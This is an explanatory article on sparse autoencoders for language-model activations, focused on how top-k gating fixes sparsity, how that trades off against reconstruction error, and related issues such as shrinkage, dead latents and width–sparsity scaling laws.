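# Top-k activation gating in language models: forced sparsity, feature quality and reconstruction error

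## What is a sparse decomposition of a language model's activations, and how is it scored?

A sparse decomposition rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few parts from a large learned collection. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, use such decompositions to look for the concepts a model represents at each point in a text. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that they train on the language model's internal state. Top-k activation gating is one way to force sparsity on an SAE by keeping the k largest values in a layer and setting the others to zero. Some researchers also build the same gate into the language model itself.

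A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it has one list of d numbers per token, called the activation vector, x. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, d is 768. Many sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Later layers have no other source of information about the text, so whatever the model uses from that point on must be in these vectors.

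### Why single neurons are hard to read

Where a layer applies an activation function to each entry of its activation vector separately, researchers call the entries neurons. Some neurons have a clear meaning, but many do not, which makes the vector hard to interpret one entry at a time. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small language model with 512 neurons in its middle layer and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A reader cannot tell from a high value on this neuron which of the four kinds of text is present. Such a neuron is polysemantic, while a unit that responds to one recognisable concept is monosemantic.

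The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature here is a property of the input that the model itself represents. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors, and the model has more features than the space has dimensions. The directions therefore cannot all be perpendicular, because a space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions.

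A d-dimensional space has room for far more than d nearly perpendicular directions. If any two unit-length directions can have an inner product of up to ε, the number that fit grows exponentially with the dimension, roughly as $e^{c\varepsilon^2 d}$ for some constant c. However, features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in two dimensions, whose directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring features are present at strength 1, a readout along the first direction returns 1 + cos 72° = 1.31 instead of 1, and the extra 0.31 comes from the neighbour.

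Interference does little harm when features are rare, because overlapping features seldom appear together. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions and read them back through a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

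Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that when two features share a single dimension, one pointing up and the other down, a purely linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, while a ReLU readout recovers nearly all of it as the features become rarer. Sparsity makes the stored features recoverable, which is the main reason to look for a sparse decomposition rather than any other kind.

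Elhage and colleagues worked with toy networks and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". A polysemantic neuron also does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a network can store its features in perfectly perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, and each neuron will still respond to a mixture of features. When neurons are polysemantic, a researcher therefore has to find the feature directions instead of reading individual neurons, whether or not the network uses superposition.

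### The sparse autoencoder

Consider the activation vector at the token "Canada". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, suggest that one might expect it to be a sum of directions for concepts such as "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Each direction is multiplied by a number for how strongly the concept is present:

$$x \approx b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_n d_n$$

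Here $d_i$ is the i-th direction, $z_i$ is its strength, and b is a constant offset. The number of directions, n, is much larger than d, but for any one token nearly all the strengths are zero. For "Canada", perhaps only the four above are nonzero.

Nobody hands the researcher the directions. An SAE has to learn them from a large sample of activation vectors, and it also has to learn how to compute the strengths for a new vector. It does this in two steps, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write as follows for the basic version:

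$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts an offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the activation vector and multiplies the result by $W_{\text{enc}}$, a matrix with n rows and d columns. Each row's product with the vector gives a score for one unit of the SAE. The encoder adds a bias to each score, and the ReLU sets every negative score to zero. The second line is the decoder. $W_{\text{dec}}$ has d rows and n columns, and its i-th column is the direction $d_i$. The decoder multiplies each column by its strength, sums the results and adds the offset back to produce $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction of x.

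Each of the n units, together with the direction it adds, is called a latent, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Early papers, including one by Bricken and colleagues, also call latents "features". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rightly distinguish the two terms, because a latent is part of the SAE, and researchers have to establish whether it matches a feature of the language model.

Training adjusts both matrices to make $\hat{x}$ close to x while few latents are active. In the basic version it minimises

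$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' strengths, multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher chooses. Without some pressure toward sparsity, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could copy its input through without separating it into features. A top-k gate makes the second term unnecessary because it fixes how many latents can be active.

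Dictionary sizes vary widely. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of 512 neurons using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

The encoder is just a single matrix and a ReLU, even though stronger methods exist for finding sparse sums. This is partly because a simple encoder needs little enough computation to train on billions of vectors. Bricken and colleagues also worried that a stronger method could recover structure that the language model cannot use. An encoder that resembles one of the model's own layers should be about as good as the model at extracting features from superposition.

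### Scores for sparsity and reconstruction

L0 measures sparsity. It is the number of non-zero latents for an input, and researchers usually average it over many tokens:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert z(x) \rVert_0\big]$$

If "Canada" activates four latents, its L0 is 4. Real SAEs activate more. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, says researchers typically examine L0 values from 20 to 200. A lower L0 means a sparser code, which gives a person fewer latents to read.

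For reconstruction, the basic score is the mean squared error:

$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2\big]$$

(Some authors also divide by d.) The raw number means little by itself, because activation vectors are longer in some models and layers than in others. Gao and colleagues therefore divide it by the error of a trivial method that predicts the average activation vector, $\bar{x}$, for every token:

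$$\text{normalised MSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2\big]}$$

The fraction of variance explained is 1 minus this ratio, so a normalised error of 0.1 means that 90% of the variance is explained. An SAE that explains 0% does no better than using the average vector for every token.

These scores weigh an error only by its size, and the language model may not. A small error along a direction that later layers depend on can change the next word, while a larger error elsewhere may change nothing. So researchers also measure downstream loss. They run the model on some text, replace x with $\hat{x}$ at the chosen layer, let the remaining layers finish, and look at the predictions. If p is the model's original distribution over the next token, $\hat{p}$ the distribution after the replacement, and t the token that actually comes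 next, the two usual versions are

$$\Delta \text{CE} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \hat{p}(t)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(t)\big]$$

$$\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, \hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{\hat{p}(v)}\Big]$$

The first, the cross-entropy difference, measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting real text. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the whole next-token distribution has shifted, summing over every token v in the vocabulary. It can be large even when the probability of the correct token has hardly changed.

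One kind of score can improve without the other. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models at target L0 values of 80 and 160. The higher L0 barely changed the variance explained but generally improved downstream loss.

Some papers report downstream loss as a percentage, the "loss recovered". Karvonen and colleagues define it as $(H^* - H_0)/(H_{\text{orig}} - H_0)$, where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ its loss when zeros replace the activation vector. Almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure, because putting zeros in the residual stream damages the model so severely. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues recovers 98.2% of the loss. They also report that a language model would need only 10%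 of GPT-4's training compute to match the loss measured with the SAE's reconstruction in place.

### Scores for the quality of latents

None of the scores so far measures what an individual latent means. Researchers use other tests for that, three of which are especially common.

To compute the automated interpretability score, a language model reads passages on which a latent activates and writes a short description of the latent. A language model then uses the description to predict which other passages will activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of those predictions. Overly broad descriptions can do well on such tests. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Under an earlier version of the method, a description covering every use of "stop" scored highly for this unit.

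In sparse probing, the researcher chooses a concept, such as the language or sentiment of a text, and picks the few latents whose activity differs most between examples with the concept and examples without it. The researcher then trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy means that a small number of latents capture the concept. The test covers only the concepts that researchers choose to include, and Gao and colleagues concede that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

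Ablation means setting one latent to zero and measuring how the model's predictions change. Bricken and colleagues did this with a latent that seemed to respond to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The ablation result is stronger evidence than the activation pattern that the model uses the latent. SAE training uses only the activation vectors, so a latent could reflect a regularity in the text that the model ignores, and removing it would not change the model's predictions.

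These tests take more work than L0 and MSE and give less consistent results, which helps explain why L0 and MSE remain popular. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four variants of one SAE design three times each. Seven of the 34 metrics tested distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those seven were reconstruction metrics.

### The model's own features

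What researchers would really like to compute is how well an SAE recovers each feature of the model. Shi and colleagues give the formula for the theoretical case in which the features are known:

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \hat{f}_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[f_i]}$$

Here $f_i$ is the true value of feature i on an input, and $\hat{f}_i$ is the value that the decoder reads back. This score has the same form as the fraction of variance explained, with $f_i$ in place of x. We can record x by running the model, but we don't know the true $f_i$ for a real language model, so we can't compute this score for one.

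The features that a decomposition tries to recover are somewhat loosely defined. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They preferred the last without committing to it. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are made of features or features are just a convenient description. They had some evidence for the first view: an Arabic-script latent in one model had a sister latent in a second model, trained from a different random start, and the activations of the two correlated at 0.91.

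Gao and colleagues describe a hypothetical SAE with infinitely many latents, only one of which is active at a time. It could keep a separate latent for every possible activation vector and reconstruct each vector perfectly, yet reveal no structure. Its L0 would be 1 and its error zero, the best possible result on both scores. No real SAE is infinitely wide, but the example shows that these two scores alone are not enough to tell whether an SAE is good. Karvonen and colleagues call the curve that plots one against the other "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE.

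L0 is computed from z, and reconstruction error is computed from x and $\hat{x}$. A top-k gate fixes L0 by design, and training reduces the reconstruction error. Since neither formula includes a term for the language model's features, these two measures do not show whether the resulting latents correspond to anything the model uses.

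## How does a top-k gate force sparsity?

A researcher training the basic SAE can't set its L0 directly. They pick a penalty weight λ, train the SAE, count how many latents are active, and try another λ if the count is too high or too low. With a top-k gate, the researcher picks the number of active latents, k, before training, and the gate applies that limit to every token.

### The gate, step by step

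Gao and colleagues write the encoder of a top-k SAE as

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

The decoder is the same as in the basic version, and the training loss is just the squared error, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$. The SAE processes each activation vector in four steps:

1. Score each of the n latents.
2. Sort the scores to find the k largest.
3. Keep those k scores as the strengths of their latents, and set the other n − k strengths to zero.
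4. Decode the k remaining strengths into a reconstruction.

Scoring takes much of the computation, because it involves all n latents while decoding uses only k columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$.

Take a dictionary of five directions that all have length 1 and are all perpendicular to each other. Suppose that, after subtracting the offset, the activation vector is

$$x - b_{\text{pre}} = 3.0\,d_1 + 2.1\,d_2 + 2.0\,d_3 + 0.4\,d_4 - 0.5\,d_5$$

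and that the encoder reads off each coefficient correctly, so the scores are 3.0, 2.1, 2.0, 0.4 and −0.5. With k = 3, the gate keeps the first three. The reconstruction is missing $0.4\,d_4 - 0.5\,d_5$, so the squared error is 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41. No other choice of three latents gives a smaller error. This is only certain because the directions are perpendicular. A real dictionary has more directions than dimensions, so its directions overlap, and the k highest scores may not belong to the k latents that would reconstruct x best.

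Any threshold between 0.4 and 2.0 would have kept the same three latents. Gao and colleagues point out that their gate acts as a threshold that changes with each input so that exactly k latents pass.

"Exactly k" needs a qualification. If k were 5 in the example, the gate would keep the score of −0.5, and the decoder would subtract some of $d_5$. A negative strength is awkward to interpret if a strength is supposed to measure how much of a concept is present. Researchers therefore often add a ReLU, which sets any negative score among the k largest to zero. The example then has four active latents instead of five. In general,

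$$L_0(x) = \min\big(k,\ \text{number of positive scores}\big)$$

so k is an upper limit. The difference is usually tiny. Gao and colleagues found that the k largest scores are almost always positive for reasonable values of k, and that training curves with and without the ReLU are indistinguishable. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured the gap in SAEs with 128 latents, trained on a synthetic model with eight-dimensional activation vectors. The average L0 was 12.92 at k = 13, 8.99 at k = 9 and 4.00 at k = 4.

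Gates also differ in how they rank scores. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, describes a gate that ranks them by absolute value. At k = 4, this gate would keep −0.5 instead of 0.4 in the example. A ReLU would then set the −0.5 to zero, leaving three active latents instead of the four that ranking by signed value would leave.

### Which parameters receive gradient

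An SAE learns by gradient descent. For each parameter, the training program computes how a small change would affect the loss, and then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers it. Write $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the error and $w_i$ for the i-th row of the encoder. If latent i is active, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,e \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = -2\,(d_i \cdot e)\,(x - b_{\text{pre}})$$

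If the gate has set latent i to zero, the gradients for $w_i$ and $d_i$ are both zero. Changing $d_i$ has no effect on the reconstruction, because the decoder multiplies it by zero. A small change to $w_i$ alters the latent's score, but not by enough to bring it into the top k. The offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ is part of every reconstruction, so it can receive gradient whichever latents are active.

In the example, the error is $0.4\,d_4 - 0.5\,d_5$. Switching on the fourth latent would reduce it, but neither $w_4$ nor $d_4$ receives any gradient from this input. Only the directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ do, and the update tilts them slightly toward the missing part.

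Gradient descent therefore never directly corrects the choice of latents. It improves the reconstruction from the latents the gate has already chosen, and the choice changes only indirectly, when updates change the scores on later inputs. A latent outside the top k on one token can still learn from other tokens where it is in the top k, but latents die if they fall outside the top k on every token, because they then can't learn at all.

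### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

Before top-k gates, researchers usually made SAEs sparse with the L1 penalty, the term $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ in the loss of the basic SAE. They used L1 as a substitute for L0, the number of active latents. Gradient descent can't reduce L0 directly, because almost any small change to the parameters leaves the number the same, so its gradient is zero. L1, the sum of the latents' strengths, does have a useful gradient, and reducing it pushes weak latents to zero. It also weakens the latents that should be active, an effect called shrinkage.

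With perpendicular directions, we can work out the effect exactly. Each latent contributes $(s_i - z_i)^2 + \lambda z_i$ to the loss, where $s_i$ is the true coefficient and $z_i \ge 0$ the strength that the SAE assigns. The minimum is at

$$z_i = \max\big(s_i - \lambda/2,\ 0\big)$$

So the penalty subtracts the same amount, λ/2, from every active value, and removes any latent whose coefficient is smaller than that. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derive the same pattern of a constant reduction that eliminates weak features completely. With λ = 0.8, the penalty subtracts 0.4 in the example:

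| True coefficient | Strength with top-3 gate | Strength with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Squared error** | **0.41** | **0.89** |

Both methods keep the same three latents, so both have an L0 of 3. The L1 version has more than twice the error because each of the three active values is 0.4 too low, which adds 3 × 0.4² = 0.48. More training would not fix this, because the SAE has already minimized its total loss, which includes the L1 penalty. The low values give a total loss of 0.89 + 0.8 × 5.9 = 5.61, while the correct values would give 0.41 + 0.8 × 7.1 = 6.09.

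An SAE can also halve a latent's L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving the latent's strength and doubling the length of its direction. Researchers have to prevent this, for instance by resetting every direction to length 1 during training. A top-k SAE has no L1 penalty, so this step is optional, although Gao and colleagues kept it because it slightly reduced the error.

To measure shrinkage in trained SAEs, Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and the set of active latents for each input, then searched for the strengths that minimised the error. The best strengths were higher on average than the encoder's for SAEs with an L1 penalty, but not for top-k SAEs. Bal repeated the test on the synthetic model with about four active latents per input. Refitting raised the L1 strengths by 22.5% on average and lowered the top-k strengths by 0.05%.

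The refit also reduced the error of Bal's top-k SAE by 64.8%. Before the refit, the SAE's strengths were too high about as much as too low, so they were inaccurate but had no overall bias. When directions overlap, multiplying by one matrix doesn't generally give the best strengths, even if the set of active latents is right. Bal's model is tiny, but Gao and colleagues also saw a noticeable drop in error when they refitted top-k SAEs trained on a real language model.

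The L1 penalty causes other problems besides shrinkage. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) proposed the Gated SAE, which computes which latents are active separately from how strong they are, and penalises only the first computation. To find out why it worked better, they took an ordinary L1 SAE, froze its directions, and trained only a scale and a shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAE. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the Gated SAE's better directions. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that refitting the strengths closed only part of the gap between ReLU and top-k SAEs. Researchers who choose top-k to avoid shrinkage, as in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, may therefore be getting a larger benefit than the one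 they cite.

### From image recognition to language models

Makhzani and Frey introduced the top-k gate for images in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), before the language models that researchers now study with it existed. Their encoder was always the transpose of their decoder. They used no ReLU or other activation function, so the network is linear once the gate has chosen the k units. They backpropagated the error only through those units, as in the gradients above.

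*k-Sparse Autoencoders* presents the method as an approximation of an older sparse coding algorithm that needs less computation. The older algorithm estimates which k directions are present by comparing each direction with the input, then solves a least-squares problem to find the best strengths for those directions. It repeats both steps until the answer settles. The k-sparse autoencoder makes the estimate once and, instead of solving the least-squares problem, takes a single gradient step per round of training. The encoder never solves for the best strengths on a given input, which helps explain why refitting still improves a trained top-k SAE.

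Makhzani and Frey also proved that one guess can be enough. Suppose the input is exactly a sum of k directions of length 1, with positive strengths from $z_1$ (the largest) down to $z_k$ (the smallest). Let μ be the largest absolute inner product between any two directions in the dictionary. The k highest scores then identify the correct directions if

$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2 z_1}$$

For three latents with strengths 3.0, 2.1 and 2.0, the right-hand side is 1/3, so no two directions may have an inner product above 0.11. This limit shrinks as k grows, and with k = 100 it is only 0.005 even if all the strengths are equal. GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions can't fit 32,768 directions that close to perpendicular. The gate may still pick the right latents in an SAE of that size, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

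A simple classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, misread 7.20% of the digits when it used raw pixels and 1.95% when it used the output of a denoising autoencoder, a rival method. When it used the output of k-sparse autoencoders with 1,000 units, the error was 1.54% at k = 40, 1.35% at k = 25 and 2.10% at k = 10. These values of k apply to training. The classifier could use more units, and the best result came from keeping the 75 largest. At least for recognising digits, making the code sparser reduced errors up to a point and then increased them.

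Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied the gate to language models in 2024. They wanted to train SAEs with millions of latents, which is laborious with an L1 penalty because every change of size may require a new search for λ. Fixing k let them compare SAEs of different widths at exactly the same L0 and fit a formula for how the error depends on n and k. They also let the encoder and decoder matrices differ after training began, and worked out how to keep most latents alive.

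Current work generally starts from this recipe. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), for example, adapts it to transcoders, sparse networks that reproduce a layer's output from its input. It ranks latents from several layers together and takes its method for reviving dead latents from Gao and colleagues.

### How top-k compares with other activation functions

Gao and colleagues compared top-k on GPT-2 small with the basic ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, the Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, and ProLU, which sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. They trained the alternatives with several learning rates and values of λ. The alternatives had about as many dead latents as the top-k SAEs or fewer, so dead latents don't explain why they did worse.

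At 32,768 latents, top-k had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0, but was only comparable to Gated. At 131,072 latents, it had a lower downstream loss than all the alternatives at the same L0. With L0 fixed at 128, its advantage over ReLU in reconstruction error grew as the dictionary became wider. Gao and colleagues conclude that top-k performs best overall, which is a stronger claim than their reconstruction results at 32,768 latents support on their own.

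Anthropic researchers, writing on the site Transformer Circuits, tried to replicate the improvements. They found that Gated and top-k SAEs both performed significantly better than the L1 SAE, and similarly to each other. Together, the two comparisons are strong evidence against the plain L1 penalty but much weaker evidence for top-k over Gated.

The choice between top-k and Gated SAEs may depend mainly on convenience. A Gated SAE still has a λ to tune, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that it takes 50% more computation per training step than an ordinary SAE of the same width. A top-k SAE lets the researcher set L0 directly, and the extra loss that Gao and colleagues use against dead latents adds about 10% to the computation.

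### Dead latents

Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active on any of the last 10 million tokens. When they trained SAEs without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died. Dead latents waste computation because the encoder still scores them. They also leave the SAE with a working dictionary much smaller than its full width, which makes reconstruction error substantially worse.

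Latents die because those outside the top k receive no gradient. Early in training, some latents happen to score highly on many inputs. They receive updates, become better at reconstructing those inputs and tend to stay in the top k, while the rest receive no updates. Makhzani and Frey had already seen this with k = 15 on MNIST, where the same hidden units kept having the highest activity and "dead" units never changed. They solved it by starting with k = 100, so that every unit had a good chance of selection, and lowering k steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

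A ReLU also blocks the gradient of an inactive latent, so SAEs without a top-k gate can have dead latents too. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

Gao and colleagues used two remedies. The first was to initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that $w_i$ and $d_i$ start out pointing the same way. Each latent then scores highly on inputs that its direction can help reconstruct, so if it enters the top k, its contribution is likely to be useful from the start. Makhzani and Frey kept the two matrices tied throughout training, whereas Gao and colleagues tied them only at the beginning.

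The second remedy is an auxiliary loss, which gives dead latents something to learn from. After the normal reconstruction, the training program takes the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ and finds the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them. It decodes those latents to get $\hat{e}$, an attempt to reconstruct what the active latents missed. The full loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

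where α is small, typically 1/32. The dead latents don't take part in the main reconstruction, so L0 stays within its limit. But their parameters now receive gradient, which moves them toward parts of the activation vector that the rest of the dictionary handles badly. If this raises their scores enough, they enter the top k on ordinary inputs and are no longer dead.

In the SAEs from *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), the auxiliary gradient directly reaches only the selected dead latents and the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, although changing the offset can alter every latent's score. At most 3 of the 16,384 latents in each SAE were dead at the recorded checkpoints.

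Gao and colleagues used both remedies when they trained a 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4, and 7% of its latents, or roughly 1.1 million, were dead. The 90% figure comes from SAEs with 2 million latents trained on GPT-2 small, so the two percentages are not a direct before-and-after comparison. But their tests on those smaller SAEs show that the two remedies together account for most of the reduction in dead latents.

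*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) provides a cleaner test of the auxiliary loss, although on text embeddings (vectors that represent whole passages for search) instead of a language model's activations. Its SAEs had 9,216 latents. At k = 64, the auxiliary loss reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38, and at k = 128 from 1,296 to 184. These averages come from only three training runs, and the number still dead with the loss varies a lot between runs, but the effect is far larger than that variation. Without the auxiliary loss, the share of dead latents fell from 29% at k = 64 to 14% at k = 128 and 4% at k = 256. This fits the explanation above, since a larger k lets more latents receive gradient on each input.

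He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 sparse networks on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B without the auxiliary loss, and report in *Llama Scope* that dead latents were rarely a problem. They initialized most of the networks with a transposed encoder and, much like Makhzani and Frey, lowered k gradually, from the full dimension of the activation vector to its final value over the first 10% of training steps.

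Very small values of k remain difficult. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data with known features, found that dead latents increased at an L0 of 15 despite the auxiliary loss. It found this in two related types of SAE, including BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs instead of to each one. Many of the latents counted as dead did still activate, but very rarely. *SynthSAEBench* interprets this as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution, in which part of the dictionary still activates but contributes almost nothing.

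## Why can L0 improve while reconstruction gets worse?

L0 falls when an SAE uses fewer latents, and fewer latents can usually reproduce less of the activation vector. Lowering k in a top-k SAE therefore tends to improve the sparsity score and worsen the reconstruction score.

### Why a smaller k leaves more out

The five perpendicular directions in the earlier example have coefficients 3.0, 2.1, 2.0, 0.4 and −0.5. The squared error is the sum of the squares of the coefficients that the gate removes.

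| k | Coefficients removed | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1, 2.0, 0.4, −0.5 | 8.82 |
| 2 | 2.0, 0.4, −0.5 | 4.41 |
| 3 | 0.4, −0.5 | 0.41 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

Raising k from 2 to 3 removes most of the remaining error, and raising it from 3 to 4 barely reduces it further. With a ReLU after the gate, k = 5 also leaves an error of 0.25.

The same pattern holds for any fixed dictionary, including one with overlapping directions, as long as the strengths are the best possible ones. Write the smallest error that at most k latents can achieve as

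$$E_k(x) = \min_{\lVert z \rVert_0 \le k} \lVert x - b_{\text{pre}} - W_{\text{dec}}\,z \rVert_2^2$$

Every code with at most k non-zero strengths also has at most k + 1. Raising k therefore adds codes to choose from and takes none away, so the minimum can't go up:

$$E_{k+1}(x) \le E_k(x)$$

Lowering k improves L0 and either raises the reconstruction error or leaves it unchanged. This is true for every token, so it is true for the average. Retraining the dictionary for each k doesn't change the argument, provided that training finds the best dictionary each time, because the best dictionary for k can still be used at k + 1.

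At the other extreme, an SAE with k = d could reach zero reconstruction error using random, meaningless directions, because any d linearly independent directions span a d-dimensional space.

Trained SAEs don't find the best strengths, so their error can rise with k. Suppose $x - b_{\text{pre}}$ is $d_1$, a second direction $d_2$ has an inner product of 0.6 with it, and each encoder row equals its direction. The scores are then 1 and 0.6. The reconstruction is perfect with k = 1, but with k = 2 the decoder also adds $0.6\,d_2$, which makes the squared error 0.36. The best code would give the second latent a strength of zero, but the encoder scores each latent separately and can't account for the overlap.

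Gao and colleagues saw something similar when they changed k after training. The error kept falling as they raised k slightly above its training value, then became substantially worse. They interpret this as overfitting to k, which makes sense because the training loss never includes the strengths of latents outside the top k. Training on the error at k plus one eighth of the error at 4k largely solved the problem, although the SAE then did slightly worse at k.

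### L0 is a setting

Researchers usually plot the trade-off as a sparsity–reconstruction curve, with L0 on one axis and reconstruction error on the other. Each trained SAE is one point, and training with a different k gives another point on the same curve. A better training method should lower the whole curve.

Under a top-k gate, the researcher chooses L0, so a low value is not a finding about the language model. The experiment can measure how much reconstruction error remains at that L0.

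Public releases of SAEs make this plain. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, has L0 values of 50 or 100 in the names of the SAEs. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models on a grid of widths and L0 values, with 10, 50 and 150 as the options at selected layers. Their SAEs use a JumpReLU gate, which keeps every score above a learned threshold, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. But they also describe a training penalty that pushes this number toward a target $L_0^\star$:

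$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\,\big(\lVert z \rVert_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2$$

With an L1 penalty, lowering L0 also adds error through shrinkage.

### A scaling law for width and sparsity

How much error does a given reduction in k cost? Gao and colleagues trained top-k SAEs of various widths and values of k on GPT-4 activations until the error had almost stopped falling. They then fitted this formula to the normalised error:

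$$L(n,k) = \exp\big(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n\big) + \exp\big(\zeta + \eta \ln k\big)$$

The fitted coefficients are α = −0.50, $\beta_k$ = 0.26, $\beta_n$ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term falls as the dictionary gets wider. The second term doesn't contain the dictionary width n, so according to the formula this error remains however wide the dictionary becomes.

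For dictionaries of 2²⁰ latents (about 1 million) and 2²⁴ latents (about 16 million), the formula gives:

| Latents | k | First term | Second term | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 128 | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.277 |
| 1 million | 32 | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 |
| 16 million | 32 | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| 16 million | 128 | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.231 |

At 1 million latents, lowering k from 128 to 32 makes the code four times sparser but raises the error from about 0.28 to 0.36. Making the dictionary 16 times wider at k = 32 only brings the error down to about 0.30. Matching the original 0.28 at k = 32 would take roughly 75 million latents, though this estimate is sensitive to rounding in the coefficients.

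Since γ is negative, extra width helps more when more latents are active. Each doubling of n reduces the first term by 11% at k = 32 and by 14% at k = 128.

The 16-million-latent rows are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE of that width, but they lacked the resources to train it to convergence and left it out of this series. They also limit the formula to small values of k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d.

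### The error that width does not remove

The second term accounts for more than half of the error in every row of the table, and it falls by only 11% when k quadruples. Gao and colleagues included it because it made their fits much better, though they write that they didn't initially see why it should exist. One explanation they offer is that activation vectors contain some unstructured noise. Latents can't capture noise efficiently because it has no recurring parts.

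*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. The combinations of any k directions form a flat space of at most k dimensions. If the activation vectors lie on a curved surface, a flat space can match it closely near one point but not further away. A dictionary would have to cover the surface with many small flat pieces, and some error would remain between them.

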